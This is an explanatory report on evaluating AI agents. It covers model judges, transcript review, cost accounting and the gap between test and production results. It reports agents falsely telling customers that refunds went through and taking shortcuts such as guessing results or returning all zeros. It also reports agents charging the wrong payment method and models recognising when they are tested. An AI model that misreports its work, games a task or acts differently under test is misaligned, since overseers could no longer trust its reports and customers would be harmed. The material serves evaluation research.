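Li's results for code are much less encouraging. The judges read a bug report and an agent's code change, but couldn't run the code. Li compared their verdicts with the official tests for 35 sets of results on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

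| Judge | Median false-acceptance rate | Median false-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

Two of the judges passed about two thirds of the changes that had failed the tests. Some of those changes were probably correct, since many SWE-bench Verified tests reject correct changes. The judges were most lenient on tasks that few other agents had solved, where unfair tests are most common. Still, faulty tests are unlikely to explain all these acceptances. A team that can run its code has little reason to use a model judge to check whether it works.

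A disagreement can also mean that the judge and the code grade different things. On τ-bench, one of Li's judges penalised an agent for a procedural habit that the official grader ignores, and so preferred another agent that scored nine points lower on the official measure. Whether that is an error depends on whether the shop cares about the procedure.

### What sways a judge

Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended with a false claim such as "your refund has been processed". The share was nearly half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result.

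Advani tested whether five judges could tell these false claims from real successes. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, judges rated failures that ended confidently 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on average than failures the agent admitted.

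Simple classifiers that looked for typical words and phrases scored about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. They had the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled conversations, and their scores fell below 0.70 when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were also older models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a test, checking the database avoids the problem.

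An agent's confident claims may have less influence on judges of code. Li added the agent's final message to the judge's input for a random subset of the code changes and found no sign that this led judges to pass more of the failed ones. The message may have had little influence because the judges already had the whole code change.

Transcript length may also bias judges. Advani reports that in AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated phone apps, judges treated a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished. However, this comparison included only failed trials, so it doesn't measure how often length leads a judge to pass bad work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) lists a planned test of transcript length as its next step, so good evidence is still missing.

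Judges might also favour agents built on their own model family. Li checked this in Lù and colleagues' transcripts and found mixed evidence. A Claude judge passed Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. But all 15 graders in the comparison were lenient towards Claude, by an average of 5.0 points, so the Claude judge was only slightly more lenient than average. A Llama judge was stricter with Llama's failures than with others, and a Qwen judge was more generous with Qwen's successes. Only three of the 14 such comparisons were statistically significant. Using a judge from another family takes little effort, but it won't remove the other biases.

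The clearest pattern in Li's data is that judges pass failed attempts more often when they come from strong agents. On SWE-bench tasks, the false-acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the weaker half, after allowing for differences in the tasks they failed. Faulty tests could explain part of the gap, because a strong agent that fails an unfair test is more likely than a weak one to have produced correct work, which the judge is right to pass. But the same pattern appeared in the web transcripts, where experts rather than tests decided what counted as success. Those transcripts covered only four agents, too few for a firm conclusion.

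### When to recalibrate

If the judge's model or prompt changes, the team should run the new judge on a saved set of labelled transcripts and compare the results. This takes little work because the labels already exist. But it can't detect a problem caused by a new version of the agent, since none of the saved transcripts come from that version.

Correcting a new agent's score with the judge's error rates on an old agent can mislead. Suppose the old agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge wrongly fails 10% of its successes and wrongly passes 40% of its failures. The judge then reports a success rate of 70%. The new agent also succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge still fails 10% of its successes, but its failures look better and the judge passes half of them, so the reported rate is 74%. If the team corrects this figure with the old error rates, it gets (0.74 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.10 −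 0.40) = 68%. The raw score rises by 4 points and the corrected score by 8, although the true success rate hasn't changed.

The correction divides any change in the judge's behaviour by 0.5, which doubles it. For a judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash's median error rates, the divisor would be about 0.25, which would roughly quadruple the change. In 20 comparisons between successive versions of coding agents, reusing the old version's error rates increased the judges' average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

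Judges can still rank very different agents, and they put Li's 35 sets of results in broadly the same order as the tests did. They are less reliable for choosing between two similar versions. In one upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort set-up, the test score fell by 0.4 points, while the scores from two judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

For a release decision, Li recommends having people label a random sample of tasks for both versions. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can make the estimate only slightly more precise. With 80 labelled tasks, the verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would.

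### The limits of human labels

Human labels contain errors too. In Lù and colleagues' study, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the transcripts they both labelled. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of agents using phones, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time.

A judge can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, although Shopify treats the agreement between its experts as the upper limit. If two experts disagree on about 11% of transcripts, and their mistakes are independent and equally frequent, each of them is wrong on about 6%. A perfect judge would then agree with either expert on about 94% of transcripts, compared with the 89% on which the experts agree with each other.

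People agree less when the question is more detailed. *AlphaDiana* (2026) asked two annotators to mark which of 17 types of error appeared in each transcript. They agreed on 86.8% of the marks, but their kappa was only 0.47, because most types of error are absent from most transcripts and annotators would often agree on "no" by chance. The study's model judge agreed with one annotator 84.5% of the time and with the other 91.5%, so a team that hired only one of them would have got a noticeably different measure of the judge's quality depending on which one it hired.

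Human reviewers get tired, and a confident closing message can mislead them too, so they should have access to the final state of the environment, as Lù and colleagues' experts did. In that study and the one on phones, the annotators discussed their disagreements and settled on one label. This improves the labels, but a team should also save the original verdicts, because an initial disagreement between experts may mean that the rubric is at fault. A judge that agrees with the expert whose verdict was dropped hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

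### What a model found in 1,634 transcripts

A model can also search transcripts for problems that no grader was designed to catch. Kapoor and colleagues did this for HAL, their agent leaderboard, with a tool called Docent. They had GPT-5 read 1,634 transcripts from three suites: AssistantBench (finding information on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench Hard. For each suite, they wrote six sets of criteria covering violated instructions, misused tools, recovery from mistakes, checking of results, obstacles in the environment, and cheating or shortcuts. They repeatedly revised the criteria, usually until they formed a full decision tree.

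In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the official answer online. Some of the examples look more like accidents than cheating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched for files about the dog genome, and one result was a Hugging Face page containing the test question. The model recognised the page as part of a benchmark and kept searching. In another case it found the answer "McDonald's" in a published dataset and then tried to verify it. The count of eight therefore includes agents that found an answer without copying it. Answers that turn up in an ordinary search are a problem for the suite whether or not the agent copies them.

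Agents took shortcuts on the other two suites as well. One couldn't run the simulations in a scientific paper, so it guessed which of two methods used more energy, based on how such methods typically behave. Another had to calculate a grid of values and returned all zeros.

Kapoor and colleagues also report that agents met an environmental barrier, such as a crashed browser or a missing software package, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The figures for the separate suites show how far this explains the failures:

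| Suite | Failed trials with a barrier | Successful trials with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 40% | 11% |

On SciCode, agents often succeeded despite a barrier, so removing it might not have made the failed runs succeed. On AssistantBench, the criteria counted a barrier only when the agent had given no final answer, which almost guarantees that barriers and failures appear together. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an agent would have succeeded without the barrier. To find out, they would have had to restart each trial from the point of failure with the barrier removed.

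### Wrong payments and a leaked test

The most harmful actions came from a fourth suite, the airline tasks of τ-bench, which isn't part of the 1,634 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. In another trial, it bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment. GPT-5 also used a wrong payment method, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the instructions allowed $100. A success rate counts each of these the same as a trial in which the agent declines to help.

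Kapoor and colleagues removed this suite from their main analysis because they also found, using Docent, that the agent's prompt contained real tasks from the test. The tasks were among the worked examples that the agent harness from τ-bench's official repository puts into the prompt. The team had already spent about $1,000 on the runs and discarded all the scores. Checking the prompt file before the first run might have prevented this, but few teams would suspect an official repository. The wrong payments are still informative, since leaked test examples should make such mistakes less likely.

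To check Docent's flags, people read a sample of them by hand:

| Suite | What the flag reported | Flags checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broken instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Agent checked its results | 31 | 100% |
| τ-bench | Broken instructions | 36 | 94% |

The checks show that these flags were usually right. They don't show how many problems Docent missed, because nobody checked a sample of unflagged transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues explain that missed problems are much harder to find in long transcripts. The checks also didn't cover the flags for barriers or shortcuts, so the figure of roughly 40% depends on GPT-5's unconfirmed judgement. The individual examples are better supported, since the paper reproduces the relevant parts of the transcripts.

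### A routine for reading transcripts

Passing runs can hide as many problems as failing ones, though teams tend to read the failures first because they want to fix them. On AssistantBench, Docent flagged the agent for breaking an instruction in 45% of the successful trials, often because the agent had stated something without looking it up. Advani cites a study of τ-bench in which 27% to 78% of the passes, depending on the agent, involved a breach of procedure.

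The following routine works for a suite of a few hundred trials:

1. Draw 30 passes and 20 failures at random, spread over as many tasks as possible.
2. Hide the grade and the name of the agent, so that they don't influence the reviewer.
3. Have the reviewer read the transcript, look at the final state of the environment and write down a verdict with a reason.
4. Reveal the grade. For every disagreement, decide whether the fault lies with the agent, the grader, the task or the reviewer.
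5. Give ten of the transcripts to a second reviewer, to see how far the verdicts depend on the person.
6. Separately, read the suspicious cases: trials where the code grader and the judge disagree, trials without a grade, unusually quick passes, and anything a model has flagged as a shortcut or a harmful action.

The team can estimate how common a problem is only from the random sample, because it picked the suspicious cases for looking bad. If 3 of the 30 random passes turn out to be wrong, the best estimate is that 10% of all passes are wrong. If all 30 are sound, up to about 10% of the others could still be wrong.

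Reading random transcripts is also a poor way to find rare harm. If an agent uses the wrong card in 1% of trials, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has only a 39% chance of seeing it. A model can read every transcript and flag possible cases for a person to confirm. A team that relies on the model should add a few transcripts with known wrong payments to find out how many it misses.

Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week, and it doesn't accept a score until someone has examined the test and read some of the transcripts. The sample should change each week, because reviewers who keep returning to the same tasks will miss problems in the rest of the suite.

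## Measuring what a completed task costs

Reading transcripts every week takes staff time, which is part of what a test costs. A team that looks only at the model provider's invoice will miss this and several other items. The full cost of a trial is the sum of these:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| New input | Tokens not yet in the cache × input price or cache-write price |
| Cached input | Tokens read from the cache × cached price |
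| Output | Tokens the model writes, including its reasoning × output price |
| Tools | Number of calls × fee per call |
| Sandbox | (Time running commands + idle time) × price per hour |
| Retries | Extra attempts × average cost of an attempt |
| Grading | Judge's tokens × judge's prices, plus grading sandbox time × price per hour |
| Human review | Share of trials reviewed × hours per review × hourly pay |

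If a sandbox costs $0.10 an hour and a trial takes half an hour, the sandbox adds 5 cents to the trial, mostly for idle time while the agent waits for the model. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on one trial in ten, review adds an average of $1.00 per trial. Using snapshots to cut the idle time would therefore save only a few cents. Crashed trials also cost money, even if the team leaves them out of the success rate.

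### How caching changes the bill

Tokens are usually the largest item on the provider's invoice. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent harness sends the whole conversation again each time. If the first prompt has P tokens and each of n calls adds d more, the total input is:

input tokens = n × P + d × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

An agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and makes 40 calls, each adding 2,000 tokens, sends 1.96 million input tokens in total, although the conversation is only 88,000 tokens long at the last call. Doubling the calls to 80 raises the total input to 7.12 million, 3.6 times as much.

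Caching avoids most of this cost. The provider stores its processed version of the conversation so far and charges much less to reuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the price page for that model, lists $10 per million tokens for input, $12.50 for writing to the cache, $1 for reading from it and $50 for output. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Mythos 5.1, except that reading from the cache costs $0.25. If the model writes 500 tokens in each of the 40 calls, the trial costs:

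| | No caching | GPT-6 Astra, cached | Claude Mythos 5.1, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $19.60 | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Cached input | – | $1.87 | $0.47 |
| Output | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $20.60 | $3.97 | $2.57 |

This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. But comparing only their input and output prices would show no difference.

The saving depends on timing, because Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes. If the agent runs a six-minute compilation near the end of this trial, the cache expires and the harness has to write all 88,000 tokens again, for $1.10 instead of 2 cents. A one-hour cache avoids this but costs $20 per million tokens to write on Mythos 5.1.

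The agent harness can also break the cache by accident. A cache works only up to the first changed token, so a harness that puts the current time at the top of the prompt loses all the savings. Shortening old tool results saves tokens, but the harness then pays full price for everything after the change. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a comparison of coding harnesses by a Belgian research centre, found that one release of Claude Code read only 30% of its input from the cache, while a corrected release read 97%. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, that fault would raise the average price of a million input tokens from about $1.30 to $9.07. The success rate might not change, so only a record of cached tokens would reveal the fault.

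Providers also offer a 50% discount on batches of requests that can wait. A model judge that grades saved transcripts can use it, but an agent rarely can, because it needs each response before taking the next step.

### Cost per success and the cost of failure

The simplest way to combine cost and accuracy is:

cost per success = total cost of all trials ÷ number of successes

Suppose agent A costs $0.50 per trial and succeeds half the time, while agent B costs $1.20 per trial and succeeds 90% of the time. On 1,000 tasks, A costs $500 for 500 successes, or $1.00 per success. B costs $1,200 for 900 successes, or about $1.33 per success, so A looks cheaper.

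This leaves out what happens to the failures. If a member of staff has to repair each one, the cost is:

cost per task = cost of a trial + failure rate × cost of a failure

If each repair costs $5, A costs $0.50 + 0.50 × $5 = $3.00 per task, and B costs $1.20 + 0.10 × $5 = $1.70. The two agents cost the same when a repair costs $1.75, so to choose between them, a team only needs to estimate whether its repairs cost more or less than that.

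Cost per success is the right measure if the team can retry until an attempt works. A then needs two attempts on average, which cost $1.00. But the team has to check each attempt to know whether it failed. If a check costs $1, each success costs $3.00 with A and $2.44 with B, because A needs more checks per success. B becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about 38 cents. Running a project's own tests may cost less than that, but paying a person to check will cost more.

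Retrying also helps only if a new attempt has a fresh chance of success. If A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, and the team allows three attempts, each solved task costs $0.50 and each unsolved one wastes $1.50. The cost per success is then $2.00 instead of $1.00. Real agents are somewhere between these extremes, as the repeated trials of business tasks showed.

Finally, the failed attempts have to be harmless. A coding agent's bad fix can be thrown away with its sandbox, but a refund to the wrong card can't be discarded that way. Even rare failures can account for most of the average cost of a failure. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. If one failure in 100 caused an unrecoverable loss of that size, it would add about $20 to the average cost of a failure, four times the $5 repair. A small test suite could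 easily contain no such failure, so a team should estimate the cost of rare failures separately instead of relying on its test average.

### The cost-accuracy frontier

When many agents are available, plotting their accuracy against cost can rule most of them out. An agent is on the *cost-accuracy frontier* if no other agent, or mixture of agents, is at least as accurate for the same money or less. Mixtures count because a team can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. If one agent scores 20% for $10 and another scores 60% for $100, splitting the tasks evenly at random gives 40% for $55. An agent that scores 35% for $60 is therefore off the frontier, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate.

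The best-known results of this kind come from HAL, Kapoor and colleagues' $40,000 leaderboard. They are from 2025 and are now out of date, since the models have successors and prices have changed. On average, less than a third of the models tested on a suite were on its cost-accuracy frontier. The most expensive model was on it in only one of nine suites. The cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven, which shows that it was good value but not that it was accurate enough to use.

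Princeton University's leaderboard lists several pairs of agents with similar scores and very different costs:

| Suite | Agent | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | SeeAct with GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171 |
| Online Mind2Web | Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| SciCode | Tool-calling harness with o3 | 9.2% | $111 |
| SciCode | Single-answer harness with o4-mini | 9.2% | $1.74 |
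| τ-bench airline | General-purpose harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.0% | $42 |
| τ-bench airline | Tool-calling harness with o4-mini | 56.0% | $11 |

On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing suite, the cheaper agent cost about $1.35 per success and the other about $13. With 300 tasks and one run each, the two-point gap in accuracy could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap in cost. Kapoor and colleagues use this pair to show how much the agent harness affects cost, but the two agents also ran different models, so the gap can't all be attributed to the harness.

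Raising the reasoning setting often didn't help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy stayed the same or fell. Most of these were single runs, so some of the declines are probably noise, but a team should still test the cheaper setting before paying for the higher one.

### Why dollars and tokens give different rankings

An agent can use few tokens and still be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier in three of eight suites when they counted tokens, but in only one when they measured cost in dollars. At the time, it cost $15 per million input tokens, compared with $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it had to use far fewer tokens to compete on price.

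Dollar cost measures what a team pays, but prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, which could move it onto the frontier without any change in its behaviour. Token counts aren't affected by price changes, but a token from a large model takes more computing power than one from a small model, so token counts alone aren't a fair measure of cost. The best record gives the number of new input, cached input and output tokens, along with the prices on the day, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

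HAL's leaderboard listed costs as if every token were new and charged at the full price, even though SWE-Agent, the harness for one of its coding suites, used caching. In the 40-call example above, the same mistake would overstate the bill by a factor of five to eight.

### What the agent harness adds to the bill

In imec's comparison, three harnesses worked on 64 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with two open models. imec ran the models on rented graphics processors, which cost the same per hour whether the model is writing or waiting for a tool. The cost of a run is therefore its duration multiplied by the hourly rate:

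| Model | Agent harness | Tasks solved | Cost of the run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Codex | 31 | $9.40 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 33 | $10.26 | $0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 28 | $10.16 | $0.36 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 | $22.80 | $0.69 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 | $45.00 | $1.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Pi | 32 | $45.00 | $1.41 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the choice of harness doubled the cost but hardly changed the number of tasks solved. With Qwen3.8-27B, it made little difference to either. imec's summary gives the cost of a solved task as $0.35 to $0.70, but those figures are the total cost divided by all 64 tasks. Dividing by only the solved tasks, as in the last column, roughly doubles them.

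The figures for Pi are also too favourable. One or two of its agents kept getting stuck, repeating the same text until they reached a four-hour limit. Because imec expected a fix, it excluded the affected runs. Excluding them is reasonable for estimating the cost of a repaired Pi, but a team using Pi at the time would have paid for those hours.

These results apply to rented machines. Costs would be different with a provider that charges by the token. With Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code sent 35% more input tokens than Codex, but its run cost only 9% more. With a poor cache, the extra tokens would add much more to the cost.

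### How fast prices are falling

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes the method, which is to find, at each date, the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 a question.

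*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that, across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. An agent's bill also depends on how many steps the agent takes, which a price per question doesn't capture.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 on another. After adjusting for quality, Zhu estimates in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) that token prices only roughly halved in a year, and that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The exact rate is uncertain because Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

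The estimates partly measure different things. Roodman and Bye hold the score fixed and always switch to the cheapest model that reaches it. A team whose refund agent is already good enough can do the same and save a lot, but a team that moves to each new top model may save nothing, because it pays for more reasoning on every task. In either case, a six-month-old cost comparison is a poor basis for a decision today.

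### The cost of the evaluation itself

The price of a test grows with each decision about its size:

evaluation cost = tasks × trials per task × versions tested × cost per trial

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects the cost of running three recent models once through several suites. SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935, depending on the model. Running five trials per task would raise that to about $3,600 to $4,700 for each version of an agent, and testing 20 versions would cost at least $71,500. Because of high costs, Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their agents only once and could give no error bars.

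Which model is cheapest depends on the suite. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified, at $935, but by far the cheapest on Commit0, which tests building software libraries, at $64 compared with $674 for Claude 5. A team can estimate its budget more reliably from a few trials of its own tasks than from another suite.

Running cheap checks first saves money without weakening the final test. The harness can run the reference solutions and graders before it calls a model, then try 20 tasks to see whether the new version works at all. Suppose a full run costs $800, the 20 tasks cost $32, and one version in four fails them badly enough to skip the full run. Testing 20 versions then costs $12,640 instead of $16,000. People review the versions that are still candidates last.

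Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed past results to see when part of a suite leads to the same decision as the whole. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much to run as the full suite. But this subset always missed part of the required mix of airline, retail and telecom tasks, and it led to several wrong conclusions about which agent was better.

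### Smaller suites and shorter trials

It is better to choose a subset by difficulty. Tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails don't help rank them, so *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only those that 30–70% of past agents have solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks across seven suites and preserved the rankings well. Random subsets of the same size did well on average, but a single unlucky draw could give a ranking that only loosely resembled the one from the full suite.

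Such a subset has several drawbacks:

- Its scores aren't comparable with scores on the full suite. Ndzomga could predict rankings for new agents much better than absolute scores.
- It needs past results from at least five to ten agents, and preferably about fifteen.
- It ages. When agents improve, tasks of medium difficulty become easy and no longer separate them.
- It drops the tasks that agents nearly always pass, which are the ones a regression suite needs.

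Huang's results are less encouraging. A reliable decision between two agents required 15% of the tasks on AppWorld and 25% on τ-bench, but 90% on SWE-bench Verified. With a quarter of the SWE-bench tasks, the method made few mistakes only because it left 94% of comparisons undecided.

Ndzomga measures whether a whole leaderboard stays in roughly the same order, while Huang requires a decision about most individual pairs, including close ones. Under the hardest conditions, Ndzomga's best method for each suite still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, but the other 10% are likely to be pairs of agents with similar scores. A team comparing two versions of its own agent is comparing such a pair, so Huang's standard is more relevant to it.

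Extra tasks are sometimes not worth paying for. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separates real differences between agents from variation due to tasks and harnesses, and measures reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed model and harness, already scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise those scores by at most about 0.1, because each suite had been run with only two or three harnesses.

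Someone choosing a model for many kinds of work should therefore test it on a wider variety of tasks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine suites instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. A company testing its own refund agent doesn't need that variety. But the high reliability scores for complete agents come from leaderboards with large differences between entries, so they don't prove that a small suite can distinguish between two similar versions of an agent.

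A team can also shorten the trials. Shi and colleagues trained a small program on past transcripts to predict whether a trial would succeed, and stopped each trial once the prediction reached a high enough confidence. In one example, the agent made the correct fix at step 23 and spent another 22 steps testing it. On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of trials early and saved 26% of the steps. Its predictions were 95% accurate, and each agent's score changed by an average of 1.1 points.

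This is useful for rough comparisons, but release tests should run to the end. A shift of 1.1 points could hide a small regression, and the program learned from older agents, so it may misjudge one that works differently. Also, if a trial stops at step 23, nobody will find out that the agent would have deleted a file at step 40.

### Why test latency may not match production

Completion time also matters to customers, but a large parallel test measures it badly. Kapoor and colleagues recorded how long their agents took but don't consider the timings reliable, because hundreds of agents running together hit rate limits, compete for the network and wait for virtual machines to start. They therefore plan to time a small sample of trials run one after another.

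If an agent makes 40 model calls of 3 seconds each, the calls take two minutes in all. If 10% of them hit a rate limit during a test and wait another 30 seconds each, the total doubles to four minutes. A customer at a quiet hour would not have that delay. A test can also underestimate how long a task takes. Hundreds of trials that start with the same prompt can keep it in the cache, while the first customer of the morning has to wait for the model to process it afresh.

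Throughput is also misleading. In imec's run of Claude Code with Qwen3.8-27B, eight agents working at once completed a task about every two minutes between them, but a developer would have waited almost 16 minutes for the average task.

To estimate production latency, a team can run a separate sample of trials at several times of day, with about as many agents running at once as it expects customers. Recording the waits for the sandbox, the model, the tools and any retries separately shows which of them to fix. The team should report the slowest 5% of trials as well as the median. Measuring the slowest 5% properly takes a few hundred trials, since in a sample of 40 it is only two.

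## Why test results can fail to hold in production

A test and the product can differ in more than speed. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse, but Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use at first showed nothing wrong. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a test of the models alone would have missed all three.

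### Three changes to Claude Code

| Change | Dates | Tests before release | What users noticed | How Anthropic found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 – April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | The agent seemed less intelligent | User complaints |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 – April 10 | No fault | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | User reports and over a week of investigation |
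| Length limit in the prompt | April 16 – April 20 | No fault in several weeks of testing | Worse code | A broader set of evaluations |

The first change lowered the default *effort*, a setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks, but it misjudged which setting users would prefer. It announced the change inside the product and then made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default.

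The second change was meant to reduce costs. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the next request is charged at full price for the whole conversation, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point. Because of a bug, the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, and the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Each deletion also invalidated the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

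This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and test trials normally run without a break. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public build.

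The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

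Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation or say whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points. One bad result among several evaluations can be a false alarm, although the same drop in two models makes that less likely. The original tests may also have included some tasks of the right kind, but too few to detect so small a drop.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad evaluation suite on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will hold changes that might reduce quality for a waiting period, then release them gradually. More of its staff will use the exact public build, and its automated code reviewer will see related repositories. When Anthropic gave the reviewer those repositories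 and the faulty code change, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

The broader suite directly addresses the prompt problem. Using the public build would have helped less with the reasoning bug, because Anthropic had also tested that build and missed the bug.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the servers that ran the company's models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third came from a compiler and could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next.

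A fault that affects 0.8% of trials can lower the success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, a drop that few test suites can detect. Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an affected trial may still pass. Anthropic's remedies included more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on production systems.

### Where the differences come from

In these incidents, the test and production systems differed in several ways, and each kind of difference needs its own check. The simplest kind is a different build or setting, which a program can catch by comparing the build and settings recorded for a test run with those in production.

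Long and resumed sessions are harder to cover, because trials that always start clean miss the states that build up over a day's work. Some tasks should start partway through a long session, with old messages, half-finished edits and an expired cache.

Other differences between the test and production appear gradually, even if the two matched perfectly on the first day. Engineers call this *drift*, and it makes test results a worse guide to production.

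The mix of requests can drift. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months. A test suite that matched these developers' habits in February would have been out of date by the autumn. They are early adopters, so habits elsewhere may have changed more slowly. The developers' most common specific request was to explain existing code, which tests limited to bug fixes don't cover.

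Tools and data change too. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a customer-profile service that began to time out and returned old or default values instead of an error. The system treated these values as complete, wrongly approved some requests, and logged no failures. The paper gives no figures for this case. A sandbox with a fixed, healthy copy of the service would not reproduce the problem.

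A provider can replace a model without changing its name, and even a planned upgrade can affect users of other models. Anthropic wrote a length-limit instruction for Opus 4.7, but it also reached users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Graders can go out of date while the agent stays the same. If a shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, a grader with the old rule will fail a correct refund on day 45. Old tests can also fail to show an improvement. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests required a single answer and didn't measure the model's gains on longer tasks.

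### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. A refund agent might check a customer's identity more carefully if the customer's name and order look invented.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests were. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests, including SWE-bench. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called `solution.py`.

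A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested during the task. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests, which look for deception and other misbehaviour, and in 26.8% from another. The figure was 0.018% in real conversations, and Williams and colleagues found no such reasoning in the capability tests.

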